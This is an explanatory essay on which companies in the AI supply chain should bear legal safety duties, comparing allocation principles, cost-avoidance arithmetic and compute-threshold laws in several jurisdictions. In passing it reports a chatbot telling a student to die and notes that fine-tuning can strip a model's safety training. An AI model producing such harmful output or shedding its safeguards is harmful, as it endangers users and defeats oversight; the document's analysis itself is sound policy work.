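# Who should carry AI safety duties: developers, cloud providers and deployers

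## What are AI safety duties, and who could be made to carry them?

AI safety duties are legal obligations on companies to find, limit and disclose the dangers of artificial intelligence. The main ones are to test a powerful model before releasing it, to report serious incidents to the authorities, to protect the model from theft, to keep records and to check who the customers are. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains duties of this kind, as do newer laws in California and New York. Every such law must specify a duty-holder, the person or company that owes the obligation and pays the penalty for breaching it. There are usually several candidates, because most AI products involve several companies.

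### From the chip to the hospital ward

Suppose a hospital buys an AI assistant that drafts discharge letters and answers nurses' questions about drug doses. The small software firm that sells it took a general-purpose language model from a large AI company and adapted the model to clinical work.

The supply chain behind this product starts with chips, which companies such as Nvidia design and TSMC manufactures. A chip supplier knows its buyers and can refuse a sale, but it usually cannot tell what a buyer computes. Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud fill data centres with the chips and rent out computing power, storage, networks and tools for running models. Nearly all AI deployments depend on cloud providers, according to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025). A cloud provider knows who holds each account and how much capacity it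 uses, and can suspend it, but has no control over what a customer's model learns.

The model developer gathers data, much of it from outside suppliers, and trains the model. Cost keeps this group small. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer conservatively estimate, in their December 2024 post *Global AI Governance*, that developing a model as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4 costs around a hundred million dollars. Companies that train at or near the largest scale are called frontier developers. A developer knows its model's limits and recorded failures, and it can retrain the model. But it does not know how people will use the model, as Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*. In the invented case, for example, the developer may never have heard of the hospital.

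How much control the developer keeps depends on how it releases the model. If customers reach the model through an API, an interface that passes their requests to servers running it, the developer can change the model or cut a customer off. If the developer publishes an open-weight model, anyone can download it, often from a hosting site such as Hugging Face, and then run and alter it. The developer cannot recall those copies.

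The software firm is a downstream developer. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, use the term for anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies a model someone else built. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, here perhaps thousands of old discharge letters. The firm knows which letters it used, but it may not know if the fine-tuning made the model less safe. Williams and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data unintentionally weakened a model's safety training.

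The same firm is also an integrator, since it builds the model into a product with a log-in page and a link to patient records. Many integrators connect a model to their software without modifying the model. They generally see neither the model's early development nor what customers later do with the product, according to *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, a June 2026 paper from BSA, the software industry's lobby group.

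The hospital is the deployer. It decides which wards get the assistant, whether a pharmacist checks the assistant's answers about doses, and who hears complaints, so it is well placed to notice a wrong dose. The nurses are the users, who choose what to type and whether to believe the reply. The patient is at the end of the chain and had no part in any of this.

Nobody along this path sees all of it. A small example is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a product gives the model before the user's question. *Position is Power* (2025) describes how each organisation in the chain can add its own instructions but see only those. The hospital's instruction to give every dose in milligrams may be added to two other sets of instructions that the hospital has never read.

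One company can also fill several of these roles. OpenAI trains models, supplies them to other firms and runs a chatbot. Google rents out computing power and trains models too. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses over 13,000 public documents to map the relationships between about 9,700 organisations, and describes the result as a network with loops rather than a line. The search started from 36 large model providers and could not include private deals, so the map is probably least complete around firms like the hospital's supplier. A rule that cloud providers must check their customers would not cover a developer that runs its own data centres, so some proposals use the wider term "compute providers", which includes companies that supply computing power only to themselves.

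Laws and papers use these terms differently. The AI Act's "provider" is whoever develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and its "deployer" is whoever uses the system other than for personal purposes. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) sorts AI incidents by these definitions. Reed and colleagues call the firm in the middle the "deployer", but under the Act the deployer is the hospital. Hacker and colleagues explain that the Act treats a deployer as a provider if it puts its own name on an existing high-risk system or uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose such as medical diagnosis. A hospital that let its letter-writing assistant start suggesting diagnoses could therefore take on a provider's obligations.

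### Models, systems and training compute

Laws attach some duties to AI models and others to AI systems. The model is roughly like an engine and the system like a car, a comparison BSA uses. According to the AI Act's preamble, models need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems.

The line between a model and a system is harder to draw than the comparison suggests. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers, reviewed more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents, and found no clear and consistent pair of definitions. They propose defining a model as its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, usually called weights) and the architecture that specifies how to calculate with them. A system would be one or more models, an interface to the outside world and the configuration that joins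 the parts.

On this test, the software firm's fine-tuning changes the model, even if the firm stores its changes in a small add-on file. The system prompts, the patient records that the assistant looks up and the screen the nurse reads are all part of the system. Filters that block dangerous answers are harder to classify, because a filter with its own trained parameters may count as part of a model, while a plain list of forbidden words does not.

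A Chinese court has already had to decide whether a fault lay in an AI model or in the app built on it. It convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. Sun and colleagues report that the court blamed the app's makers rather than the underlying model's, because components in the app had drawn out the behaviour. The distinction also matters for testing. A laboratory test of the model alone can find a danger that every later product would inherit, but it cannot show what happens once a supplier connects the model to a hospital's prescriptions. AI agents, which take actions as well as producing text, make this problem harder. The European Commission says in its published answers about the AI Act that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as a system, so the rules for such models and the rules for systems both apply.

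Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that went into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists it as a common measure. For large language models engineers use a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

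A token is a word or a piece of one. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, operations. Several laws use a FLOP threshold to determine which developers they cover, partly because a company can calculate the figure before training begins. But the figure measures the computation used in training, which is only a proxy for danger. Williams and colleagues cite research on cheap improvements made after training, such as teaching a model to use a search engine. Most raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and those that involved fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

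### The main duties

Pre-deployment testing means checking a model for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards before anyone releases or uses it. Testers may test whether the model can find exploitable software flaws or guide someone through making a biological weapon, and then whether prompts can get past its refusals. A developer may use a new model inside the company long before releasing it to the public (internal deployment), so testing just before release comes too late to catch problems during that period.

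Incident reporting rules require a company to tell an authority within a fixed time when something has gone badly wrong. The AI Act uses the term "serious incident", while California and New York use "critical safety incident" for the events that frontier developers must report. Safety engineers in older industries also record near-misses, which are events that caused no incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

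Securing model weights means protecting them from theft. The weights are computer files, so a thief who copies them has the model without paying to train it, and can then remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it at fairly low cost. The duty includes limiting staff access and defending against intruders. It no longer serves a purpose once a developer has published the weights.

A duty to keep records requires a developer to document how it trained and tested a model, or a supplier to log which version answered which question. After a wrong dose, an investigator can use the logs to work out whether the fault lay in the original model, the firm's fine-tuning or the hospital's settings. The AI Act also requires those who supply general-purpose models to make documentation available to certain companies that build on them.

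A duty to check customers, which banks call "know your customer", requires a supplier to identify its customers, verify who owns them and keep records of both. The obvious candidates for this duty are companies that sell computing power or access to a model. It is meant to make it harder for a criminal group, for example, to rent these services through a shell company.

### Duties, promises and lawsuits

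A company may do any of these things because a law requires it, because it has promised to, or because it fears a lawsuit. Strictly speaking, they are duties only where a law sets them in advance. The company must then meet them whether or not anyone gets hurt, and a regulator can penalize it for skipping a required test.

Many of these duties began as voluntary commitments. By the time Williams and colleagues wrote in early 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a framework for managing the risks of their models. These frameworks can be detailed and demanding, but a company can rewrite its own, and no regulator can fine it for doing so unless a statute makes the framework binding.

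Liability applies after harm occurs. If a patient receives ten times the right dose and sues, a court decides who pays. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to the makers of defective software and components. Under strict liability, the patient has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but not that anybody was careless. Liability is attractive to lawmakers who know little about the technology because officials don't have to work out the right precautions; the prospect of paying damages gives companies a reason to look for them.

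A long chain of suppliers makes the proof hard, though. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) expects that untangling who modified what will make lawsuits longer and more expensive. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases in which a downstream developer had caused concrete harm, and suggest that one reason may be the difficulty of proving a direct link to the modification. A claimant who has to show negligence must also show that the defendant could have foreseen the harm, and Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst for the view that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable. A duty to keep records can help, because without the logs the patient in the example has little chance of showing whose part of the product failed.

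### Why the choice of duty-holder matters

Suppose a legislature made hospitals responsible for all pre-deployment testing because that is where patients get hurt. The hospital in the example has no access to the weights and no staff who could test a language model for knowledge of weapons. Its supplier would struggle too. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) examines a downstream developer that must explain its product's predictions but cannot probe the upstream model as it would its own. The developer has to base its explanations on those from other companies, which can become less reliable as they pass along the chain. Hospitals given the testing duty would probably sign a form without testing the model.

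It would also be a mistake to require only the model developer to report harm to patients, because it might not learn of a wrong dose until a newspaper reported it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that software providers have sometimes shifted risk management onto their customers, and that this can undermine the work when those responsible for it lack practical control.

Giving everyone the duty does not settle who is responsible. If a law told the developer, the supplier and the hospital each to "ensure" that the assistant is safe, the supplier would rely on the developer's tests and the hospital on the supplier's assurances, and after an accident each could blame the others. Helen Nissenbaum, a scholar of technology and ethics, called this the problem of "many hands". *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) argues that machine learning has made it worse, since developers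 reuse other people's models and toolkits and the number of contributors has no clear limit. The number of models is also a problem for regulators. By early 2025 Hugging Face reportedly hosted over 900,000, many of them apparently modified versions of earlier ones.

Small firms have particular difficulty carrying safety duties. In *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Brown (2023) warns that companies selling directly to customers may lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk in what they sell. He wants them to have a way to send problems back up to the supplier best able to fix them.

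Some of the most forceful statements that duties must match what each company knows come from interested parties, for whom ignorance of a risk is a convenient defence. BSA speaks for software companies, and Microsoft, which rents out computing power and builds AI products, funded the work of Reed and colleagues. The limits on knowledge are real, and authors without that backing describe them too, but companies create some of them by choice. Reed and colleagues themselves give commercial confidentiality as the most likely reason that knowledge of risks stays with one member of the chain. A legislature can change that by ordering the developer to pass on its test results or the hospital to send its complaints upstream, so a law that allocates duties also partly determines what each company can know.

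## What reasons justify placing a duty on one actor rather than another?

Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, identifies four principles for assigning duties, drawn from the Act and from writing on risk regulation: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. He argues that they work together and do not give any company duties it cannot carry out. But they can justify placing the same duty on different companies, and benefit in particular is a poor guide to who can prevent harm.

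### Control

Under the principle of control, a company's responsibility grows with its power over an AI's design and operation. Product safety law puts the main duties on manufacturers for this reason. An AI developer chooses the architecture, training data and built-in safeguards, so it should deal with dangers in the model before release. A hospital that deploys an AI assistant decides who uses it and whether a person checks its answers, so the hospital should supervise its use. *Law at the Speed of AI* applies the same principle to each layer of a system, so that whoever controls a layer answers for its failures. Recording the hospital as the owner of the whole assistant does not by itself make the hospital responsible for layers it cannot control.

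One problem with basing duties on control is that a company can give control away. The AI Act relaxes some of a developer's obligations when the developer publishes a model's weights, and Teichmann explains that the developer no longer directs what others do with the model. That is a good reason not to make the developer monitor every copy, but not to excuse it from testing, because it had complete control until publication. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) raises a similar worry that companies running AI agents could avoid liability by failing to control them.

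Some harms also come from a combination of parts that no single company controls. Suppose the hospital's database sends patients' weights in pounds and the language model assumes kilograms. Each part works as its maker intended, but the recommended dose is more than twice what it should be. Reed and colleagues point out that such risks may not appear until someone uses the finished system. Companies may not look for them either. Cen and colleagues cite interview research with engineers suggesting that people in modular supply chains take responsibility only for the components they directly control.

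### Foreseeability

A company that can reasonably foresee a harm can guard against it. Developers can foresee dangers that a model poses wherever it is used, such as its ability to write malware or disinformation. Deployers can foresee dangers that depend on the setting, and Teichmann gives the examples of an employer whose hiring software might discriminate and a hospital whose doctors might trust a diagnostic tool too much. He concludes that developers should analyse broad hazards before release and deployers should assess the effects of their own use.

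How much a company foresees depends partly on how hard it looks for risks. A developer that never tests its model for knowledge of weapons can truthfully say that it did not foresee the risk. Courts deal with this by asking what the company should have foreseen, but they then need a standard for how much testing was enough, which a statutory duty to test provides. Foreseeability therefore cannot be the whole justification for a testing duty, because without that duty a company can limit what it foresees by not testing.

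Foresight is also of little use without the power to act on it. A small clinic may realise that tired staff will accept wrong doses from the screen but be unable to change what the screen displays. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who argue that accountability makes sense only where one party has both knowledge and control. AI agents make this harder because the user sets the goal but the agent works out its own steps, which neither the user nor the developer may be able to predict.

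### Benefit

Under the principle of benefit, companies that profit from AI should bear a matching share of responsibility for its effects. Teichmann compares this to the rule that the polluter pays. He argues that a bank that saves money by automating its credit decisions should spend some of the saving on staff training, monitoring and impact assessments.

Benefit does little to help a legislature choose between companies, even if it sounds like a fair basis for a duty, because nearly everyone in the chain benefits. In Teichmann's own example of the duty to keep a high-risk system accurate and secure, the developer, the integrator and the deployer all gain from its accuracy, and he uses control, foreseeability and capability to decide who does what. When a downstream developer and the original developer disagree about who should fix a fault, he would ask who controls that aspect of the model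 and who is capable of addressing it, without considering who benefits.

Assigning duties by who benefits puts them on the wrong party when the company that profits cannot prevent the harm. Suppose a research group trains a powerful model on rented computers and then gives the weights away. The cloud provider earns millions from the rental but cannot tell what the model has learned. The research group earns nothing from the model but is the only party able to test it before release. If duties depended only on who benefits, the cloud provider would have to test the model and the research group would not.

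Benefit works much better as a reason for deciding who should pay for an injury. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) quotes a 1944 opinion by Justice Roger Traynor of California's Supreme Court, who wrote that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost "among the public as a cost of doing business". His reasoning applies even if the manufacturer could not have prevented the accident, but it doesn't settle which company should pay. If a court treats an AI as a product, the manufacturer is the obvious one to pay, but if it treats the AI as the deployer's employee, the deployer must pay the AI's whole share. *Governing AI Agents* proposes assessing each company's ability to prevent harm separately from its resources to remedy it. A law could then require the developer to test a model and a well-insured deployer to compensate patients.

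Defenders of the benefit principle can reply that making someone pay for accidents can change how many happen. *Sharing Residual Liability* (Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi, 2016) distinguishes the care people take from how much of a risky activity they do. A motorist, for example, can drive more carefully or drive less. Courts can usually judge whether someone drove carefully, but they find it difficult to judge whether a journey was worth making. If motorists must pay even for accidents that happened despite proper care, they have a reason to consider that cost before every trip. Similarly, a hospital chain that had to pay for every wrong dose might keep the assistant off wards where it saves little time. This does connect benefit to prevention, but it supports liability, or perhaps a fee, and does not help a legislature decide who should run the tests.

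### Capability

Capability covers the expertise, staff, money and technical access that a task requires. Developers have the researchers and computers to red-team a model (deliberately attack it to find its weaknesses), and they can retrain it afterwards. A hospital can check the assistant against its own patients' records, which no developer could do for every customer. Access matters as much as skill. A deployer that uses a model through an API cannot explain the model's inner workings, but one that downloads the weights can at least inspect them. Teichmann adds that a small firm fine-tuning an open-weight model might reasonably have to document the model's limits and test it for the firm's own narrow use, while the original developer handles fundamental repairs.

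However, much of a company's capability depends on its own choices. A developer that dismissed its safety testers would be less able to test its models, but it would be absurd to reduce its duties as a result. Using capability alone could also place duties on bystanders, since a rival laboratory may be better at finding dangerous capabilities than the company that trained the model. Capability therefore works best alongside control. Control identifies the companies with power over the relevant part of the system, and capability then shows which of them could do the job now and which would have to hire people first.

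### The cheapest cost avoider

None of these principles accounts for the cost of precautions. *The Costs of Accidents*, a 1970 book by the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, starts from the premise that the main function of accident law is to reduce the sum of the costs of accidents and the costs of avoiding them (quoted in Posner 2005, *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*). On that premise, the law should place responsibility on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

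Calabresi was mainly concerned with who should bear a loss, but the same arithmetic can help a legislature decide who should have a duty in advance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI model has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 million of harm. The expected harm is 1% of $100 million, or $1 million a year. The net gain from a precaution is:

net gain = yearly chance of harm × size of harm × share of risk removed − cost of the precaution

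The table considers three precautions, each taken alone.

| Who acts | Risk removed | Expected harm avoided per year | Cost per year | Net gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 60% | $0.6 million | $0.2 million | $0.4 million |
| Cloud provider | 10% | $0.1 million | $0.3 million | −$0.2 million |
| 1,000 deployers together | 50% | $0.5 million | $5 million | −$4.5 million |

Only the developer's precaution is worth its cost, because the developer fixes the model once for everybody. The deployers remove almost as much risk, but each spends $5,000 to avoid $500 of expected harm. This conclusion depends on an estimate of how well the developer's precaution works. If the precaution removed less than 20% of the risk, it too would cost more than it saved.

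Posner mainly criticized Calabresi for reaching conclusions of this kind without looking at evidence. Calabresi claimed, for example, that replacing negligence suits with workers' compensation had made an "enormous" difference to the number of workplace accidents, but he cited no data. Posner cites later research that left the effect unclear, and adds that compensation may even have increased injuries by making workers less careful. Anyone who calls AI developers the cheapest cost avoiders should have some evidence of how much harm developers' precautions prevent.

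The answer also changes with the size of the harm. If the chance stays at 1% but the harm rises to $10 billion, the expected harm is $100 million a year. If each precaution removes its percentage of the remaining risk, the developer's precaution leaves $40 million of expected harm. The cloud provider's then removes $4 million for $0.3 million, and the deployers' removes half of the remaining $36 million for $5 million, so all three are now worth taking. The calculation that favours a single duty-holder for a moderate harm therefore favours several for a catastrophe, the kind of harm that laws on frontier developers mostly address.

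Now suppose that only the deployers can foresee the $100 million harm. Forty of the 1,000 deployers are hospitals whose laboratories report kidney function in an unusual format. The assistant misreads the format and recommends doses that are too high. The developer and the cloud provider have never heard of the format, so their precautions would remove none of this risk and would waste $0.2 million and $0.3 million respectively. A duty on all 1,000 deployers would still lose $4.5 million a year. But a duty on only the 40 hospitals, at $5,000 each, would cost $0.2 million and avoid $0.5 million of expected harm, a net gain of $0.3 million.

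A duty to pass information on could change the result again, because who can prevent a harm most cheaply depends partly on who has been told about it. Suppose the hospitals must tell the developer about the format, at a total cost of $50,000, and the developer can then remove 60% of the risk for $0.2 million as before. The net gain is $0.35 million, slightly more than when the hospitals take precautions themselves.

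Legislators will often be unsure who the cheapest avoider is. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) suggests putting the cost on whoever can most easily correct a wrong choice by inducing the right party to act. Where customers use a model through an API, this is probably the developer, since it has a contract with each of them and can make precautions a condition of access. A developer that has published its weights lacks this advantage. Customers have less power to set terms for developers. Participants at a meeting of officials, companies and academics convened by AI Singapore noted that banks negotiate specific terms with developers because the law holds the banks directly liable for AI failures (Norhashim, *AI Governance Roundtable #1*). But they worried that many customers have few developers to choose from and must accept the terms on offer.

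### What developers know and regulators do not

Companies hold most of the figures a regulator would need to fill in the table for a real model. The regulator can use a released product and try to make it misbehave, but without the developer's help it cannot read the training records, see which internal tests the model failed or examine an unreleased model. Participants at the Singapore meeting observed that if a developer's design choices strongly shape how the final product behaves, the developer may be the only one with detailed knowledge of its flaws. The developer's advantage is smaller when the model's weights are published.

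Lawsuits are a slow and uncertain way to get at this knowledge. Anyone who sues for negligence has to prove what the developer should have done differently. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) estimates that this takes at least the expertise and resources to audit a system from the outside, and ideally access to the company's proprietary systems. Few injured patients have the means to do such an audit or access to those systems.

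Companies could volunteer the information, but there is some evidence that they seldom do. *Whose Risks Count?* compares AI incidents with the risks the companies involved had described in filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Of 1,901 incidents that had company filings both before and after them, half belonged to a type of risk that the company had never disclosed, and fewer than 2% of incidents came to light through the companies' own reports. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to things like public information and democracy. Alphabet, for instance, had disclosed the kind of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the kind involved when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%.

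These filings exist to warn investors about financial risks, so a company that leaves out a harm to other people isn't necessarily breaking a rule. The study covers only companies that file with the commission and incidents that reached a public database, and it includes deployers as well as developers. It still suggests that companies mostly disclose what might cost them money, and that a safety regulator who wants to know about other harms will have to require companies to report them.

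Requiring information from developers makes sense even when another company could prevent a given harm more cheaply, because someone has to find out about the danger first. The same is true of deployers, since a hospital's complaint files, for example, may contain the only record of wrong doses. A company that had to report only what it already knew would have a reason not to look for problems, so reporting works better when the law also requires the company to test or monitor.

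### Two attempts to divide the duties

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) gives good reasons for placing duties on developers and for placing them on deployers. Developers make critical early decisions, have "privileged knowledge" and may be best placed to manage certain risks. Deployers choose where a system is used, which affects what harm it does, and some may fine-tune the model or use it in ways the developer never intended.

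The commenters NTIA quotes disagree about where regulators should focus. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wanted regulators to focus on the companies that deploy algorithms, because those companies make the most important decisions about how algorithms affect society. ARC, a research organisation, wanted thorough tests for dangerous capabilities. It argued that testing a model only under its intended conditions of use is insufficient and that testers should also be able to fine-tune it. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, warned that audits before deployment may miss how a system behaves in particular settings.

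NTIA concluded that developers and deployers must share responsibility. Developers should tell deployers what uses they intend, and deployers should report back on the changes they make and the actual effects. This is sensible, but NTIA leaves others to work out who should have which responsibilities. It also reports that "many commenters" wanted accountability across the whole chain, but doesn't say how many.

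BSA argues that a company's duties should fit its role. It says companies can carry out duties that match the information they have, consumers are better protected when the best-placed company acts, and the resulting rules are workable. Under this approach, a developer would describe problems in a model's design and training. The deployer would check that people use the system as intended, arrange human oversight, review outputs and receive complaints.

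BSA represents software companies, and many of their customers would be the deployers in this scheme. Those customers would do much of the continuing work, while a software company could argue that it shouldn't have to answer for anything outside its own part of the chain. The argument can still be right, as in BSA's example of a bank, which knows more than its software supplier about how it decides on loans. But most of BSA's examples are ordinary business uses, such as summarising meetings and analysing contracts. If a model can help someone write malware, the danger exists before any deployer has chosen a use for it, so matching duties to roles should put heavy duties on the developer.

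BSA also points to privacy law, which distinguishes controllers, who decide how and why to process data, from processors, who handle data on a controller's instructions. The comparison supports giving different roles different duties. It helps less in deciding what those duties should be, because the developer of a general-purpose model, unlike a processor, makes most of the important decisions about the model before a customer uses it.

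### One duty-holder or several

Whether actors should share a duty depends largely on how their precautions relate to each other. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) studies accidents that either of two parties could prevent alone, such as a collision between two barges when only one needs to change course. If both take precautions, one of them wastes money. If neither knows which of them a court will decide could have prevented the accident more cheaply, both tend to do too little, because each party's care also protects the other from liability. The paper calls this "the tragedy of common safety".

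Suppose an AI developer and the software firm that builds on its model can each install a filter for dangerous requests, and one good filter is enough. If only the prospect of a lawsuit motivates them, each may hope that the other will do it. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa show that fines for breaking a rule of conduct avoid this problem, because a company pays for a missing filter whether or not an accident happens and whatever the other company has done. Their result assumes an ideal regulator, and they acknowledge that they leave out problems such as industry capture of the regulator. With that reservation, their result supports giving the duty to one actor when a single precaution is enough.

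Other precautions make each other more useful. A developer's list of known errors is valuable only if the hospital trains its staff to watch for them, and the training is better if it uses the list. Placing a duty on only one of them would leave the other's precaution undone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly argues from the economics of accident law that when several parties can each reduce a harm, exempting one from liability encourages it to invest too little in prevention.

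When several companies share a loosely defined duty, each can avoid responsibility by blaming the others. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* points out that a model update can make this worse by introducing an error that the deployer doesn't know about and can't reverse. The remedy is to split the duty into tasks and name one company for each. In the hospital example, the developer would test and announce each update, the software firm would retest its product, and the hospital would report wrong doses. Reed and colleagues would keep the main responsibility with the regulated business that uses the AI, so that a regulator always has somewhere to start. They would also hold developers and others accountable according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm.

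A different rule should apply when a loss occurs even though everyone did their job. Economists long objected that splitting losses weakens each party's reason to be careful. Carbonara and colleagues accept this in general, but cite more recent work showing that the objection does not apply if the law splits only losses that occur when no party was negligent. A careless company would still pay for its own carelessness. When nobody can tell who contributed what, *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* suggests borrowing from American law on polluted land, under which each contributor pays its share of the cleanup and must prove any claim that it owes less. In the hospital case, the developer, the software firm and the hospital would argue over the logs among themselves, and the patient would not have to reconstruct what each of them did.

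## Which developers does the law cover, and by what test?

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that puts safety duties on companies based on the models they train. All four use training compute to identify the most powerful models. The EU's threshold is a tenth of the one in the American laws, and only the American laws also consider a company's revenue.

| Law | Models covered | Companies covered | Who has further duties | Link to the territory |
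|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models | Any provider, whatever its revenue | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Model on the EU market |
| California SB 53 | Foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | Anyone who has trained such a model or started to | Developers with over $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting affiliates | Model accessible to users in California |
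| New York RAISE Act, as amended | As in California | As in California | As in California | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | As in California | Model accessible to users in Illinois |

### How the tests work

Under the AI Act, a model is general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. That definition is vague, so in July 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines with a rough test. A model counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. A general-purpose model has systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that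 threshold or learning that it will, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, using evidence such as test results and the number of business users.

The American laws leave less to officials' judgement, because the test is whether a model exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP. The figure comes from President Biden's executive order on AI, since rescinded (DLA Piper, 2025). By the rule of thumb for training compute, a model with 170 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens just passes the EU's threshold. To pass the American one, a model needs about a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP.

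A developer can't get under the threshold by splitting its training into stages because, according to the National Law Review, the total includes later fine-tuning and other material changes that the developer makes. A large company also can't avoid the revenue test by training its models through a small subsidiary. SB 53, which the California Legislature passed in 2025, counts the revenue of any company that controls the developer or that the developer controls.

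Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Unlike the other two states, Illinois will require independent audits of these large developers from 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

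Most companies that work with AI are outside these laws. Under New York's law, a company that only uses, hosts or builds applications on other people's models is not a frontier developer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). So the hospital and its software supplier in the earlier example would have no duties under that law as long as they did not modify a frontier model. Qualifying research at accredited New York universities is also exempt. Having its headquarters elsewhere does not exempt a company, and Crowell & Moring conclude that the three laws reach effectively every major frontier developer in the world.

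New York originally chose a different test. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 covered "large developers", defined as those that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). Negotiators later replaced this test with California's definitions, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports. The change matters for well-funded companies that sell little. A laboratory that had spent $300 million on training and earned $50 million would have been a large developer under the original bill. Under the amended Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, it would have only the basic duties.

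### China and South Korea

China's main rules for generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to companies that offer a service to the public in mainland China, including through an API. The Measures have no compute threshold, so a small chatbot company can have duties in China that it would not have in California. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. The Measures do not apply to a company that trains a huge model and uses it only internally, whereas California's law requires large frontier developers to assess the risks of internal use.

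South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, covers both companies that develop AI and companies that offer products built with it. The test depends on the duty. Safety duties for the most powerful systems apply from 10²⁶ FLOP, if the system also meets conditions on how advanced and how risky it is. The government set both the threshold and the conditions by decree. Separate duties apply to "high-impact" uses, such as medical devices and loan decisions, whatever the size of the model. Foreign companies without an office in the country must appoint a local representative if they exceed certain levels of revenue or daily users.

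### Models, uses or companies

A legislature has three main ways to decide when duties begin. It can look at the model, usually by its training compute, at how someone uses the model, or at the company that developed it.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make the best case for compute in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that compute correlates with a model's capabilities and risks, that a developer can measure it early and that outsiders can verify it. A developer can't get a test score as early, because it has to train the model first. California's lawmakers seem to want the same qualities. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to consider, in its annual review of the law's definitions, whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them and whether other parties can check.

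Heim and Koessler recommend using compute only as an initial filter, not to decide which precautions a model needs. Their caution is justified because cheap improvements after training can make a model much more capable, according to research that Williams and colleagues cite. Developers now also improve results by letting a model reason for longer before it answers. The threshold does not count that extra computing because it happens after training.

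People who would regulate only uses point out that the same model can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. In his newsletter *The Batch* in 2024, the computer scientist Andrew Ng compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He would regulate those products rather than the motors. Governor Gavin Newsom of California raised a similar objection that year when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53. He complained that the bill ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting, and that smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the ones it covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which also relies on compute.

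Rules about uses fit everyday harms better. California's law covers catastrophes that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and a hospital assistant that recommends wrong doses will seldom cause harm on that scale. The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, but these do not yet apply. Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk uses in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026 with one based mainly on notifying people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

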